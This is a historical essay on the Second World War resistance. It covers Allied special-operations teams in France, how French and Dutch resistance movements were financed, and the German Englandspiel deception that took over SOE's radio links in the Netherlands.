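OSS meant to drop thirty men in north-western Brittany on the night of 5 August to save a railway viaduct at Guimiliau. One aircraft had a defective wheel and the crew of another missed the reception committee's signal, so only eleven men jumped. The group's four radios were in containers on the aircraft that failed to deliver.

The men found the viaduct intact and guarded it with Bren guns until they had trained local maquisards to take over. They also armed these maquisards with weapons from the containers that had arrived. The local FFI leader had about 250 men, but Shaver does not say how many the group armed.

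By 9 August, four days after the drop, American troops had reached the nearby town of Landiviseau. One of the group's lieutenants borrowed an army transmitter there but still could not reach London. On 13 August the group met Jedburgh team Hilary, used its radio to contact headquarters for the first time, and asked for more arms for the maquis. Shaver records no drop in response. On 17 August an American civil affairs team arrived, and Lieutenant Kern, the commander, decided that the group's work was over.

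Meanwhile, it had captured a fortified blockhouse at Roscoff without heavy weapons. The Germans inside would surrender only to genuine Americans, so Kern convinced their messenger with an identity card printed with "Washington, DC". When the Germans came out carrying their guns, the maquisards fired and drove them back in, and the Americans had to threaten to shell the blockhouse. About thirty men then came out unarmed, most of them customs officials and coastguards.

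### What the teams added to the weapons

The radios were valuable partly because the Germans had destroyed many of the clandestine links between France and England that spring. Team Frederick reached London by radio from a forest in Brittany on 11 June and asked for arms and another Jedburgh team. It sent a danger signal the next morning. That day a British fighter attacked a German motorcycle patrol on the road the team was about to cross, and Kehoe assumes that the fighter came in response to the signal. Team Augustus reported German columns, and trains stranded between breaks in the track, as targets for Allied aircraft.

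A radio also let headquarters time an attack to fit a larger plan. Wheeler's *OG PAT* describes how an Operational Group in the Tarn, in southern France, received orders to destroy a railway bridge near Mazamet. Maquisards guided the Americans there and seized the French guards. The Americans then set the charges and blew up the middle arch on the night of 14 August, hours before the Allies landed in Provence, closing the line to German reinforcements. The maquis provided knowledge of the area, but the explosives, training and date came from outside.

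The teams' authority to order supplies was limited in practice because they did not control any aircraft. Briefing officers told most of the Jedburghs bound for northern France to expect an eight-day wait. In the Aisne, Team Augustus reported 1,100 armed and trained resisters and 4,900 without weapons. Team Jacob, in the Vosges, found that only 50 of 800 volunteers had arms and asked for a large drop. Germans apparently attacked the drop zone during one delivery and caused many casualties. The team cancelled another delivery because Germans were on the field. By mid-September, a hundred of its maquisards were dead and another hundred were prisoners. Captain Gough, the only team member still free, managed to arm 200 men with help from the Special Air Service (SAS), a British raiding force nearby.

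The teams taught caution as well as the use of weapons. In the Tarn, seven maquisards welcomed the Americans, and the next day Germans shot them as they slept in a safe house. The Americans then moved to an isolated farm and slept in the woods in scattered pairs. "They taught us something there," Gilbert Brial, then a young maquisard nearby, told Wheeler. But one or two weeks of instruction was too short to turn civilians into soldiers, as the ambush east of Paris showed. According to Lewis, Jedburgh team Philip also reported that its volunteers were very enthusiastic but lost too many men in combat.

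The best example of arbitration comes from the hydroelectric plant at Eguzon, which supplied Paris. Vichy troops and Germans were guarding it when Lieutenant Colonel Serge Obolensky arrived with the 25 men of Operational Group Patrick to save it. An officer of the Communist Francs-Tireurs et Partisans arranged for him to meet Captain Clavel, the Vichy commander. Obolensky let Clavel believe he had a much larger force and asked him to tell the Germans they could leave unharmed if they did no damage. The Germans left the next morning. Obolensky then kept Clavel's men at the posts nearest the plant and placed the maquis and the Communists in two rings further out. An Allied officer could probably propose this arrangement more easily than either French side could.

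This influence had limits. At Saint-Flour, in the Massif Central, resisters were negotiating the surrender of a German garrison when a French officer sent the Germans his own message threatening to kill them. The Germans decided to fight. Operational Group Lindsey, which had come to help, had no authority over the officer.

Uniformed soldiers also gave the Germans someone they were willing to surrender to. In the Tarn, about 4,500 surrendered to a few hundred maquisards and twelve Americans. The resistance had exaggerated the number of Americans to as many as a hundred. The Americans were only part of the reason for the surrender, since the maquis had just captured a German arms train, the Allies had landed to the east, and the garrison's second-in-command was already negotiating.

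### Broken radios and unanswered requests

Lewis finds frustration, rather than failure, in the reports Jedburghs wrote afterwards. Many had trouble contacting London, and some who got through doubted that anyone acted on their messages. The studies by Lewis and Shaver describe six teams that lost the use of their own radios.

| Team | Type | What happened to its radio | How it reached London |
|---|---|---|---|
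| Jacob | Jedburgh | Stopped working; the replacement broke in the drop | SAS radio |
| Andrew | Jedburgh | Crystals lost in the drop | Radio of another Allied mission |
| Benjamin | Jedburgh | Destroyed in the drop | Radio of team Bernard |
| Donald | Operational Group | Never arrived | Radio of team Hilary, after eight days |
| Percy Pink | Operational Group | Smashed on landing | No direct contact |
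| Patrick | Operational Group | Damaged in the drop | Radio of team Hugh |

Inexperienced reception committees caused other losses. Teams Benjamin and Bernard parachuted into the Argonne over a field so small that five of the six men landed in trees, along with about thirty containers. The fifteen people who had come to meet them needed two days and three nights to collect everything.

Shaver judges that all six Operational Groups accomplished their missions, but two of them had little more than orders to harass the Germans, which were easy to fulfill. He finds no sign that headquarters gave any group a new task tied to the armies' plans once it had finished its first. The groups looked for Germans using local reports, many of them wrong or out of date. At Chazelle, in western France, one group met maquisards who were bitter because London had never sent them anything. Their only supplies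 came from containers that aircraft had dropped there by mistake.

The Allied armies were often uninterested in the resistance. When the US Third Army broke out of Normandy, it disarmed the FFI until a higher headquarters told it they were allies. American staff officers had learned not to plan beyond the front line, and the special force detachments that might have advised them sometimes received late or inaccurate reports from London, as Lewis also notes.

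### Whether the teams should have gone earlier

The Jedburghs had largely finished training by April 1944. Thirteen teams were in France at the end of June and 25 at the end of July, so more than two-thirds of the 93 teams arrived after July. Planners had assumed that a team would need at least three days to start work. With eight more days for a supply drop, it could expect its first delivery about eleven days after landing. Team Donald met the American army after four days, and Team Aubrey after seventeen. Operational Group Christopher landed with 55 men on the night of 3 September, and by the 15th the front had passed it.

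Eisenhower allowed no Jedburgh into France before the night of 5 June, according to soc.mil, the US Army's special operations website. Secrecy was a good reason for this, since a prisoner could have revealed Allied plans under interrogation. Team Frederick's briefing, for example, indicated that the Allies expected to land in Brittany as well as Normandy. Getting in was also hard because the Germans had broken up many of the groups and radio links needed to arrange receptions, and dropping blind was dangerous for both the aircrew and the team.

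The occupiers were also much stronger before the invasion. Early in 1944 the German military governor reported that fighting the resistance was his main effort. By August his men left their garrisons only in large armed groups. The Allied mission Citronelle sent its first four members to the Ardennes in April and eight more on 5 June. A week later the Germans attacked the maquis it was working with, killing five people and capturing 140. Perhaps a hundred remained free.

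Few Jedburgh teams went in during the eight weeks after D-Day, and secrecy about the landings cannot explain why. Team Frederick's experience suggests that a small team could survive in that period even when a large force could not. Frederick dropped on 9 June with an SAS force that soon numbered more than a hundred men. Large bonfires guided them in, a few kilometres from a major German headquarters, and the Germans attacked within two days. The SAS split into small parties and headed for another base 150 kilometres to the south, and many died on the way or in the fighting there. The Jedburghs hid their radios, slipped away and slept in a ditch. Simone Le Göeffic, a village schoolteacher, brought them food and found them a guide, and they kept working with the local resistance through the summer.

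## Money: French movements paid from London and a Dutch fund raised at home

People like Simone Le Göeffic, the schoolteacher who fed team Frederick in its ditch, could do resistance work unpaid and keep their jobs. Those who organised, printed or carried messages every day usually had to give up their jobs, and then needed a wage. Debruyne remarks at the start of *Le nerf de la guerre secrète*, a study of Belgian intelligence networks, that histories of the resistance tend to skip the subject of money because it fits badly with heroism.

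### What the money bought

Wages were a large cost in France. A decree of July 1942 gave full-time resisters a salary and people who kept their jobs an allowance, and even occasional helpers could claim some money. According to Wieviorka, the Cohors network paid between 3,000 and 5,500 francs a month, when the average minimum wage was between 1,050 and 1,700. Foulk (2020) reports in *The Prefect's Purse-String* that typists who worked for Jean Moulin's secretary, Daniel Cordier, got only 800 francs a month, although meeting him put their lives at risk.

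Printing was expensive too. In 1943 Libération-sud, one of the main movements in southern France, spent about a franc on each copy of its newspaper, not counting wages, and printed 130,000 copies. Movements also rented offices, bought bicycles and trucks, and supported the families of people who were arrested. The civilian budget of Ceux de la Résistance, a movement in the north, was 673,000 francs in October 1943.

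| Purpose | Francs |
|---|---|
| Opposing the forced labour draft | 300,000 |
| Local groups | 131,000 |
| Infiltrating the civil service | 87,000 |
| Secretariat | 60,000 |
| Social services | 50,000 |
| Work among factory workers | 25,000 |
| False identity papers | 20,000 |

Almost everything on this list was for sale inside France, so a movement with enough francs needed an aircraft to deliver a Bren gun but not paper or food.

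### Cash from London

Until 1942 the French movements relied on gifts from members and a few rich patrons, which were enough to get them started. Combat, which became the largest movement in the south, spent 20,000 to 30,000 francs a month in 1941, 200,000 in 1942 and between 5 and 7 million in 1943. Inflation explains little of the increase, since the price of paper rose only 2.4 times between 1942 and 1944.

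Moulin arranged the first regular payments. He had been a prefect, the official who runs a French department, until November 1940. He then surveyed the resistance groups, mostly in the unoccupied zone, and in October 1941 he brought a report on their plans and needs to London, according to Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Rapport de Jean Moulin, 25 octobre 1941*. He asked for 3 million francs (about £17,000) a month for three groups, and wanted this doubled by the end of the year.

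He parachuted back into France on the night of 1 January 1942 with 1.5 million francs, or 500,000 for each group. At the rates Cohors paid, each share would have covered 90 to 170 monthly salaries. Foulk notes that each share was also more than the largest group had collected in gifts in over a year.

By March 1943, according to Foulk, Combat was receiving 4 million francs a month, Libération-sud 1.5 million and Franc-Tireur, the third large southern movement, 650,000. Wieviorka lists almost the same sums for the last two between January and May, so his figures are probably monthly as well, but he gives only 2.5 million for Combat. Moulin handled 12 million francs between January and October 1942. Foulk puts the total sent to him from March 1942 to June 1943 at just over 200 million francs, plus $777,000 that a sympathetic banker changed into francs. If both figures are right, nearly all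 of the money came in the last eight months.

Cash was delivered by air, as weapons were. An agent could carry some in a Lysander, and a parachuted container held far more but could land in the wrong place. In January 1944 the bad weather that delayed arms also kept 77 million francs on British airfields, about as much as Combat had been spending in a year. Money was also easier to steal than weapons. In December 1943, 230,000 of the million francs meant for de Gaulle's delegation in the south went missing. In the Netherlands, SOE dropped cash to radio operators whom the Germans had already captured, and the Germans collected it.

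SOE's own circuits had a separate supply of money. F Section spent 34 million francs in 1942 and some 400 million between 1941 and 1944. Jean-Pierre Levy, the head of Franc-Tireur, had trouble persuading his members to refuse the English cigarettes and black market meals that British agents offered them.

De Gaulle's Free French lived on advances from the British government, donations from abroad and what they could extract from the French colonies that had joined them, according to *Financing the fight* (Foulk, 2019). So most of the cash that reached a French organiser in 1943, whether through Moulin or F Section, probably depended directly or indirectly on the British Treasury.

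### Money and unity

Moulin, de Gaulle's delegate, also handed out the movements' money, and he wanted them to merge and accept de Gaulle's authority. In January 1943 Combat, Libération-sud and Franc-Tireur formed the Mouvements unis de la Résistance (MUR), and Moulin chaired its steering committee. He also subsidised bodies outside the movements. The Socialists' committee in the south got 200,000 francs, and the main trade union federation got 300,000 in March and 2 million in April.

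On 27 May, in a Paris flat, he brought together representatives of eight movements, six political parties and two union federations as the National Council of the Resistance. They voted unanimously that de Gaulle should head the future provisional government. The vote helped de Gaulle because the Americans were backing a rival, General Giraud.

Foulk argues that the united southern network could not have existed without Gaullist money. This is plausible for the merger and for the number of staff the network employed by then, but it would be wrong about the movements themselves, which all existed before the payments began. Claude Bourdet, who represented Combat on the council, insisted that they had aligned themselves with de Gaulle freely, as citizens support a government they have chosen.

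Many of the movements' leaders resented the arrangement. The heads of the MUR accused Moulin of distributing the money arbitrarily. Henri Frenay, the founder of Combat, believed Moulin was keeping the movements short of money so that they would obey. Frenay thought men in occupied France could judge their own operations better than an office in London, and that discipline in a clandestine movement came from "trust and friendship", not military rank. Moulin replied that not even a revolutionary organisation could work if everyone had a say at every level.

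Foulk finds that a movement's size, rather than its politics, usually determined its share of the money. But Moulin used money to punish disobedience. In April 1943 the Communist Francs-Tireurs et Partisans balked at taking orders as a military unit, and he told Cordier to stop their payments. This did not make them obey, and London had to settle for a compromise in which they would carry out its missions first and otherwise act as they liked.

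Frenay tried to find another sponsor. In Cannes in November 1942, his colleague Philippe Monod had run into an American lawyer he knew. Allen Dulles, who ran OSS in Switzerland, used this contact to offer money and a way to send messages in return for military intelligence. The sum mentioned was 10 million francs. Frenay needed the money because young men avoiding the labour draft were pouring into the maquis and Moulin was slow to support them. Combat's envoys reached an agreement with the Americans in April 1943 without telling Moulin.

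Moulin accused them of stabbing de Gaulle in the back. He got the other two southern movements to distance themselves from Frenay, and de Gaulle's intelligence chief demanded that any American money go to a representative chosen by Moulin. The Americans then stopped paying. Cordier took this as proof that they had wanted to weaken de Gaulle all along. The historian Robert Belot thinks they did not want to interfere in a French quarrel. Wieviorka doubts this, given Roosevelt's hostility to de Gaulle, but he thinks Frenay was naïve rather than disloyal.

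The affair shows why a single paymaster had so much power. A movement with a choice of sponsors could have bargained with them, and de Gaulle's staff worked to prevent that.

### Loans and robberies in France

By early 1944 the parachuted banknotes no longer covered the cost of the resistance. In February a group of resisters set up a finance committee that met in the Paris office of André Debray, a director of the Banque de Paris et des Pays-Bas. They planned to borrow from French people with money to spare, on behalf of de Gaulle's committee in Algiers. These details come from *André Debray, the banker in charge of financing the Resistance*, by the bank's successor, BNP Paribas, which naturally shows its former director in a good light.

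The committee asked Algiers by radio to have the treasury open an account at the Bank of Algeria for "Bossuet", Debray's code name. Debray then wrote three-part cheques on it for lenders. He kept the stub, the lender took the middle part with Bossuet's signature, and the third part went to Algiers. The cheque had no address, but the bank could identify the lender by first names and date of birth. A second figure in brackets beside the cheque number was a secret check against forgery. The first loan was for 15 million francs. The BBC announced it, as it did supply drops, with a coded sentence saying that the eagle had caught fifteen little rabbits.

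Few people dared to lend at first. As the Allies advanced, more did, and the cheques traded on the Paris stock exchange at rising prices. The cheques and treasury bills together raised 600 million francs for the committee, three times what London had sent Moulin before his arrest. The lenders got their money back after the liberation.

Other resisters took money from the state. At Bourg, in eastern France, a cashier walked from the Banque de France to the local treasury office every morning, guarded by a police inspector. According to the website Maquis de l'Ain, both men had agreed not to resist a robbery. An air raid alert spoiled the first attempt, on 27 May 1944, and the cashier was late for the second, so the young resisters tried a third time on 5 June.

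A much larger robbery took place on 26 July at Neuvic, in the Dordogne. The blog Résistance Française (2014) reports that Jean Callard, the prefect Vichy had appointed in May, suggested stopping a train carrying banknotes to Bordeaux for the German navy. Four men with one pistol guarded 150 sacks containing 2,280 million francs. The maquisards staged a fight and fired a shot so that the guards would seem to have resisted. They signed a receipt at the request of a Banque de France representative.

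One sack, worth about 15 million francs, disappeared on the way to the maquis headquarters. The resisters used the rest for arms, food, hospitals, families and ransoms for prisoners, including the novelist André Malraux, though they later returned some of it to the bank. An official inquiry in 1952 accounted for most of the money.

This one train carried more than eleven times as much money as London had sent Moulin in sixteen months. But the Germans left the Dordogne within a month, so the money came too late to build a movement there. The robbery also relied on an official who may have been trying to make up for his part in the killing of three resisters in March, and such officials were easier to find once Germany was losing.

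### The National Support Fund

The Dutch resistance began raising money on a large scale before the French did. Many Dutch sailors were at sea when Germany invaded in May 1940 and chose not to come home. The Germans punished them by banning payment of their wages to their wives and children. Resisters set up an illegal Seamen's Fund to support the families, as Diplomat Magazine's *Financing the resistance* (2018) recounts. A "Landlubbers' Fund" followed for others in need, and then the National Support Fund (Nationaal Steun Fonds, or NSF).

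Walraven van Hall, a stockbroker from Zaandam and former merchant navy officer, joined the Seamen's Fund in 1942. That year he and I. J. van den Bosch started the NSF, with van Hall responsible for the west of the country, including Amsterdam. Yad Vashem's *Hall van Walraven* cites estimates that the fund supported about 8,000 Jews in the second half of the war. It also supported other people in hiding and the widows of resisters, and it financed resistance groups. TracesOfWar's *Walraven van Hall* reports that he persuaded several of these groups to work together more closely, and his role as their banker must have helped.

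He came from an old Amsterdam banking family, which helped him approach people with money. Joods Monument's *Nationaal Steun Fonds* explains that he and his brother Gijs arranged large loans from several banks, guaranteed by the Dutch government in exile in London. The fund had to keep records good enough for lenders to claim repayment, even though a list of lenders would have helped the German police. It evidently succeeded, since the blog CityEconomist (2015), drawing on the Dutch historian Loe de Jong, reports that all the money was accounted for and that the state repaid every obligation after the war.

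Gifts and loans were not enough, so van Hall turned to fraud. His associates forged Dutch treasury bills (short-term government IOUs) and exchanged them for real ones in the vaults of the central bank. The fund could then turn the real bills into cash. The bookseller Van der Velde Boeken, describing a book on van Hall, calls this his largest source of income and says he raised the equivalent of a billion dollars in 2024 money. A sales description is weak evidence for a total, so the figure is best taken as a rough indication of scale.

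The Germans arrested van Hall in Amsterdam in January 1945 and shot him in Haarlem the next month. De Jong considered van Hall the most important underground worker in the country because so many other activities depended on his fund.

### Cash and guarantees

The Dutch fund was independent in its daily work. Dutch people raised and distributed the money within the Netherlands, so they did not have to wait for moonlit flights to deliver it. The forged bills did not require a lender's trust. But a bank was unlikely to make a large loan to an illegal organisation on the word of a stockbroker who might be dead within months, so the large loans relied on backing from London.

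The government in exile's guarantee cost it nothing at the time, and it would have to pay only if it returned to power. If Germany won, the lenders would lose everything. The value of such a guarantee therefore depended on how likely people thought an Allied victory was, which is why the price of Debray's cheques rose as the armies approached. Borrowing on the same terms would have been much harder in the winter of 1940. The French movements needed cash in 1942 partly because de Gaulle could not yet offer a guarantee that many bankers would have accepted.

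Direct funding also gave the sponsor more control than a loan guarantee did. Moulin could stop a movement's cash from one month to the next, and the Allies attached conditions to the subsidy they gave Italian partisans in the last winter of the war. A guarantor could refuse to back new loans but could not take back money a bank had already lent and a family in hiding had spent.

Britain and America contributed to the Dutch loans only indirectly. The Dutch government guaranteed the loans itself, but it needed a safe place to operate, a way to get its promise to lenders, and armies that could put it back in power. The loans could also buy only what was already available in the country. They could keep thousands of people fed and hidden, but they could not supply many weapons where hardly any were for sale.

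## The Netherlands: how German counter-intelligence took over SOE's radio links

Van Hall's fund could not buy Stens and explosives in quantity, so Dutch resisters who wanted them needed someone with a radio to ask London. From the spring of 1942 until late 1943, German intelligence officers wrote such requests themselves, and SOE believed they came from its own agents in the Netherlands. SOE sent men, weapons and money, and the Germans seized them on arrival. They called the operation Nordpol (North Pole), but most people know it as the *Englandspiel*, or England game.

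### The first radio

Hermann Giskes ran counter-espionage in the Netherlands for the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service. Careless work by SIS, whose code system SOE had adopted, gave him his start. In August 1941 German police caught an SIS wireless operator who had kept old messages, some of them uncoded, at the address he transmitted from. In February 1942 they caught another, Willem van der Reyden, who explained the code system to Giskes's code expert.

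The first two agents SOE sent to the Netherlands with a radio, Thijs Taconis and Huub Lauwers, parachuted in on the night of 6 November 1941. Taconis was to form sabotage groups while Lauwers kept in touch with London. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, SOE sent them in identical clothes, with badly forged identity cards and silver coins that were no longer valid. Lauwers had not lived in the country since 1935. His transmitter did not work properly until a student found a fault in it, and he first reached London on 3 January 1942.

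George Ridderhof, an informer working for Giskes, had already found them through a reserve captain in the Ordedienst (OD), a resistance organisation made up mostly of former officers. The captain was helping Taconis and trusted Ridderhof. On 10 December Giskes found a note from Ridderhof on his desk (van Rietschoten, 2011, *De kettingreactie in het Englandspiel*). It reported that two men from London had come to build an armed organisation and would be looking for drop zones. Giskes told Ridderhof to take the story to the North Pole, which gave the operation its name.

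In January, London told Lauwers to expect weapons for Taconis's group, which hardly existed yet. Ridderhof offered a truck. The drop took place around the end of February, and one of the two containers fell into a canal.

The police arrested Lauwers in The Hague on 6 March, carrying three unsent coded messages. They caught Taconis three days later. Giskes cared more about controlling British operations in the country than about removing British agents, so he offered to keep Taconis away from a German court and a firing squad if Lauwers transmitted for the Germans. The Abwehr had no power to arrest or interrogate Dutch civilians, so Giskes shared the operation with Joseph Schreieder of the German security police.

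SOE had told Lauwers that if he was captured he could give up his code, and even work for the enemy, provided he left his security check out of his messages. This might keep him alive and warn London. When he saw how much the Germans already knew about the codes, he agreed to work for them.

### The missing security checks

Lauwers's security check was a deliberate mistake in a letter whose position in the message was a multiple of sixteen. He had used it correctly in all 17 messages he sent before his capture. He falsely told Giskes that the check was writing "stip" or "step" instead of "stop". On 19 March he sent the first message the Germans had drafted and left out the real check.

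SIS, which still handled SOE's radio traffic, noticed the omission and told SOE. Major Charles Blizard, head of SOE's Dutch section, blamed it on nerves, forgetfulness, poor equipment or atmospheric interference. Van Rietschoten adds that SOE thought the intelligence in Lauwers's messages could not have come from the Germans, and believed the first weapons drop had gone well. Neither was good evidence, because Giskes had been feeding the group invented intelligence through Ridderhof, who had also attended the drop.

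SOE briefly postponed sending the next agent. On the night of 27 March Nol Baatsen landed in the north-east, and Ridderhof met him with the correct password. Two Dutch policemen who worked for Schreieder, Leo Poos and Marten Slagter, then arrested Baatsen. Lauwers refused to send any more messages until Giskes promised again that the captured agents would live. He also thought London had understood his warning and was deceiving the Germans in turn, since it had delayed the agent and then dropped rather poor supplies.

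Lauwers later said he had tried to warn London in plainer ways. He replaced two routine three-letter signals with CAU and GHT, sent the whole word "caught" as if by mistake, and hid a message about "Jerry" in the meaningless letters that padded each telegram. Loe de Jong thought that probably nobody in England had read these letters as words. The operators only wrote down groups of letters, the decoders concentrated on the text, and the typed copies left out the padding.

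SIS burned SOE's telegrams after the war, so nobody can verify Lauwers's account of these extra warnings. The missing security checks are better established, because Major Richard Dobson, who later ran the Dutch section, confirmed in August 1945 that messages had arrived without them.

SIS's conduct shows that a security check could work. When van der Reyden left his out, SIS broke off contact. It also detected German attempts to use other SIS radios that spring. This may have been easier for SIS because it could lose one source and keep the others, whereas SOE would have lost its only link to the groups it hoped to arm.

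### How one captured radio led to the next

SOE had sent four more agents at the end of March and three in April, without telling Lauwers. One of their two wireless operators died on landing, so they all depended on the other, Han Jordaan. Most stayed free for about a month, until SOE accidentally gave them away.

On 27 April a message for Taconis arrived on Lauwers's frequency, telling him to contact one of these agents, Jan de Haas, through a tobacconist in Haarlem. Schreieder went to Taconis's cell and asked whether he knew the tobacconist. "Perhaps Martens?" Taconis said. Schreieder found the address in the telephone book and sent Poos, who posed as a resister and met another of the agents, Leo Andringa, in the shop. The next day the police arrested Andringa and de Haas.

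Schreieder told them that London had betrayed them. Andringa was so shaken that he revealed a meeting planned for 1 May in Utrecht. The police caught two more agents there, and a telephone number in one man's diary led them to Jordaan. By 9 May they had all six survivors of the group. But when Poos took Andringa to a café to identify George Dessing, an agent who had landed in February, Andringa whispered a warning in the washroom, and Dessing got away.

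Jordaan would not reveal his security check, so Giskes used Lauwers's radio to tell London that Jordaan had recruited a new operator, whose first message naturally had no check. London replied with an order to teach the new operator how to use one, and reminded Jordaan not to forget his own. After that Jordaan had little reason to hold out, and he told Giskes his check.

SOE also made the Germans' work much easier by dropping agents to reception committees from May, because British pilots had trouble finding drop zones in the Netherlands. Giskes chose the fields, and Poos and Slagter often met the agents. Each operator who landed there brought the Germans another radio and set of codes. Van Rietschoten, working from De Jong's history, counts eighteen captured links.

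| Link | Date | Radio | How the Germans got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 1942 | Lauwers | An informer and direction-finding |
| 2 | May 1942 | Jordaan | A message to Lauwers's radio led to his colleagues |
| 3 | May 1942 | A set for an agent already in prison | Two agents brought it to a drop arranged over Jordaan's radio |
| 4 | Mid-1942 | A set for a new operator in Limburg | SOE ordered the agents in link 3 to recruit someone, then dropped the set |
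| 5–7 | June–July 1942 | Buizer, Bukkens and van Hemert | German reception committees |
| 8 | October 1942 | Niermeyer, of SIS | An SOE agent landed with identity papers and money for him |
| 9–18 | October 1942–May 1943 | Ten more SOE operators | German reception committees |

*Mission not accomplished* (Judd, 2002), a review of Foot's later book *SOE in the Low Countries*, also gives the number of transmitters as eighteen, four more than Foot had counted in his history of SOE in France. The Germans probably never deceived London with all eighteen. According to TracesOfWar, SIS noticed that the security check was missing from the first message sent on Niermeyer's radio and cut off contact.

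The Germans also used what prisoners told them to appear better informed at the next interrogation. Schreieder was friendly to each new arrival and let him believe he was the first SOE agent they had caught. He and his code expert then described the man's mission, his instructors in England and even the colour of a classroom wall. Most prisoners concluded that someone in London had told the Germans everything, so they saw little point in staying silent.

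### A secret army on paper

In April 1942 Gubbins had proposed a "Plan for Holland", under which 1,070 saboteurs in 17 districts would attack German communications when the Allies invaded. Its intended leader was George Jambroes, a physics teacher with two weeks' training. He landed on 26 June carrying the plan unencrypted, and the Germans reported progress on each part of it to SOE.

His orders were to build the army with the OD, but the Germans had almost broken up the OD by then. London's information about it was five months old. By early 1943 the British believed that the first phase of the plan, including recruitment and the formation of districts, was complete.

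Giskes staged sabotage to convince SOE that its supposed army of saboteurs was active. In August 1942 SOE ordered Taconis to attack the radio masts at Kootwijk, which the German navy used to communicate with U-boats. German soldiers fired blanks there for a few minutes, and the newspapers reported a failed attack. Blizard told Lauwers that Taconis, who was in prison, had won a British decoration. A year later the Abwehr blew up an old barge full of wrecked aircraft parts in Rotterdam.

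The Germans had more trouble when London asked for an agent to come home and report. They first said that Jambroes was indispensable, and then that he had died in a gunfight in November 1942. They later reported that his successor, Karel Beukema toe Water, had died on his way to England. When Roelof Jongelie refused to answer questions, they told London that he had died after a bad landing, because London might otherwise have sent him orders that the Germans could not understand.

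These excuses worked for a long time, but they eventually worried Colonel Mattheus de Bruijne, the Dutch officer who provided SOE with volunteers, none of whom had come back. After the last three Plan for Holland agents landed on the night of 21 May 1943, he refused to send any more.

The RAF continued the arms drops until its losses led it to stop them. It had lost 12 aircraft and 83 men on these flights to the Netherlands. Aircraft losses exceeded 10 per cent of sorties, compared with a normal rate of 1 to 3 per cent.

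### Leo Marks and the messages without mistakes

Leo Marks, a codes officer in his early twenties, joined SOE in mid-1942. His job included rescuing "indecipherables", messages that the clerks could not decode because of mistakes in coding or transmission. An agent coding by hand in a hiding place was likely to make such mistakes. But late in 1942, according to the summary of Marks's memoir in Englandspiel.eu's *Secret services*, he noticed that messages from the Netherlands were always perfect, apart from some sent in the name of a single agent.

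He thought this was too good to be true. If, for example, one in ten messages from agents in hiding was indecipherable, the chance of fifty in a row without a failure would be about one in 200. A German clerk with a desk and plenty of time could produce fifty good messages without relying on luck. Better training could also have explained the record, but that was hard to reconcile with agents who supposedly kept forgetting their security checks.

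Marks put his suspicions in a report to his superiors and asked them not to discuss it with the Dutch section. He feared the section would ask its agents why they were leaving out their checks, as it had with Jordaan. In mid-March 1943 Gubbins and the officer about to take over signals questioned Marks about the report and asked who else knew of it. Six more agents flew to the Netherlands in the next ten weeks.

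Marks then arranged a trap. On 19 July a British station ended a message to the Netherlands with HH, for "Heil Hitler", the usual sign-off between German operators. The other operator answered HH at once. This was strong evidence that a German was operating the radio, but only that one radio. The story also rests on Marks's memory, because the telegrams no longer existed when he published his memoir in 1998.

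### The escape and the farewell message

The Germans held the captured agents in a former seminary at Haaren, in the south of the country. Pieter Dourlein, who had landed in March 1943, tapped out a warning in Morse on the heating pipes to a naval officer on the floor below. A doctor who worked in the building helped pass it on. A short version reached De Bruijne on 23 June, saying that the Germans had arrested eight parachutists.

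Around the same time, the head of SIS told Gubbins about eight Dutch prisoners. De Bruijne and the British decided that they had lost some agents but the organisation still existed. They continued to receive messages that seemed to come from it, sent over radios the Germans had captured.

On the night of 29 August Dourlein and Ben Ubbink squeezed through the windows above their cell doors, hid in a bathroom, and climbed down a rope made of bed straps during a thunderstorm. Giskes quickly told London that the two had changed sides and were coming to England as German spies.

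They reached Switzerland in November and reported to the Dutch military attaché that the whole organisation was in German hands. De Bruijne believed them, but his British colleague did not. When they arrived in England on 1 February 1944, SOE had them arrested, and in May they went to Brixton prison. They were released in mid-June, after the Normandy landings.

The Germans suspected that London had discovered the deception even before the two escaped agents reached England, because its messages to the captured radios had become so empty. The arrest of a Dutch intelligence agent carrying old telegrams convinced them in February 1944. On 1 April Giskes sent a last, unencrypted message addressed to "Messrs Blunt, Bingham and Successors Ltd". Blunt was Blizard's cover name, and Seymour Bingham had succeeded him. Giskes complained that the British were now doing business in the Netherlands without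 him, despite "our long and successful co-operation as your sole agent". He promised future visitors the same reception as before. He had wanted to add that the prisoners were alive, but his superiors would not let him.

### The agents and supplies lost

The Germans soon killed most of the prisoners. They moved them east that spring and shot seven at Rawicz, in occupied Poland, on 30 April. In September they took most of the others to the Mauthausen concentration camp in Austria. Guards made them carry stones weighing over 88 pounds with their bare hands, and 19 of the 47 men died on the first day. The SS killed the rest soon afterwards. A plaque in the camp commemorates 40 Dutch and seven British agents.

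Counts of the agents vary with who is included. Foot gives more than 50 captured. In August 1943 Haaren held 56, 48 from SOE and eight from SIS. Van Rietschoten notes that one researcher's table has 61 names and a longer list has 73, because some compilers include earlier SIS agents and people whom neither service dropped. A common count for SOE is 54 agents captured and 50 dead. Lauwers, Dourlein and Ubbink survived, as did Trix Terwindt, whom SOE had dropped for the British escape service MI9.

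Estimates of the wider toll vary even more. TracesOfWar reports De Jong's figures of 130 dead and over 200 imprisoned, while the Germans claimed more than 400 arrests. Van Rietschoten writes that hundreds of people died in addition to the agents.

In 95 drops the Germans collected 570 containers holding 33,000 pounds of explosives, 800 Stens, 60 Brens, 2,300 pistols, 8,000 grenades and 75 transmitters. They also got 450,000 guilders in cash. The listed figure of 50,000 rounds of ammunition looks far too low. It would mean 16 rounds per gun, whereas the standard loads for France would have included about 415,000 rounds for these weapons.

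SOE sent the Netherlands enough firearms to give each of the 1,070 planned saboteurs almost three. By comparison, aircraft from England had dropped only 380 containers to the whole of France by the end of March 1943. Delivery figures alone could give the false impression that SOE had armed a Dutch secret army.

### Incompetence, tunnel vision or deception

Many people in the Netherlands found incompetence on this scale hard to believe. Some suspected a traitor in London. Others thought the British had sacrificed the agents to mislead the Germans about the invasion, and Lauwers believed this for the rest of his life. A Dutch parliamentary commission investigated the affair after the war and blamed British blunders and skilful German work. Its chairman called the accusation of deliberate sacrifice horrendous. But the commission did not have all the evidence, because Blizard refused to testify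 and the telegrams were gone.

De Jong and Foot also blamed incompetence. In Judd's summary, Foot lists unsuitable agents, instructors who knew little about the Netherlands, senior officers busy with other countries, and pressure for results. Foot had full access to the surviving SOE papers and found no deception plan.

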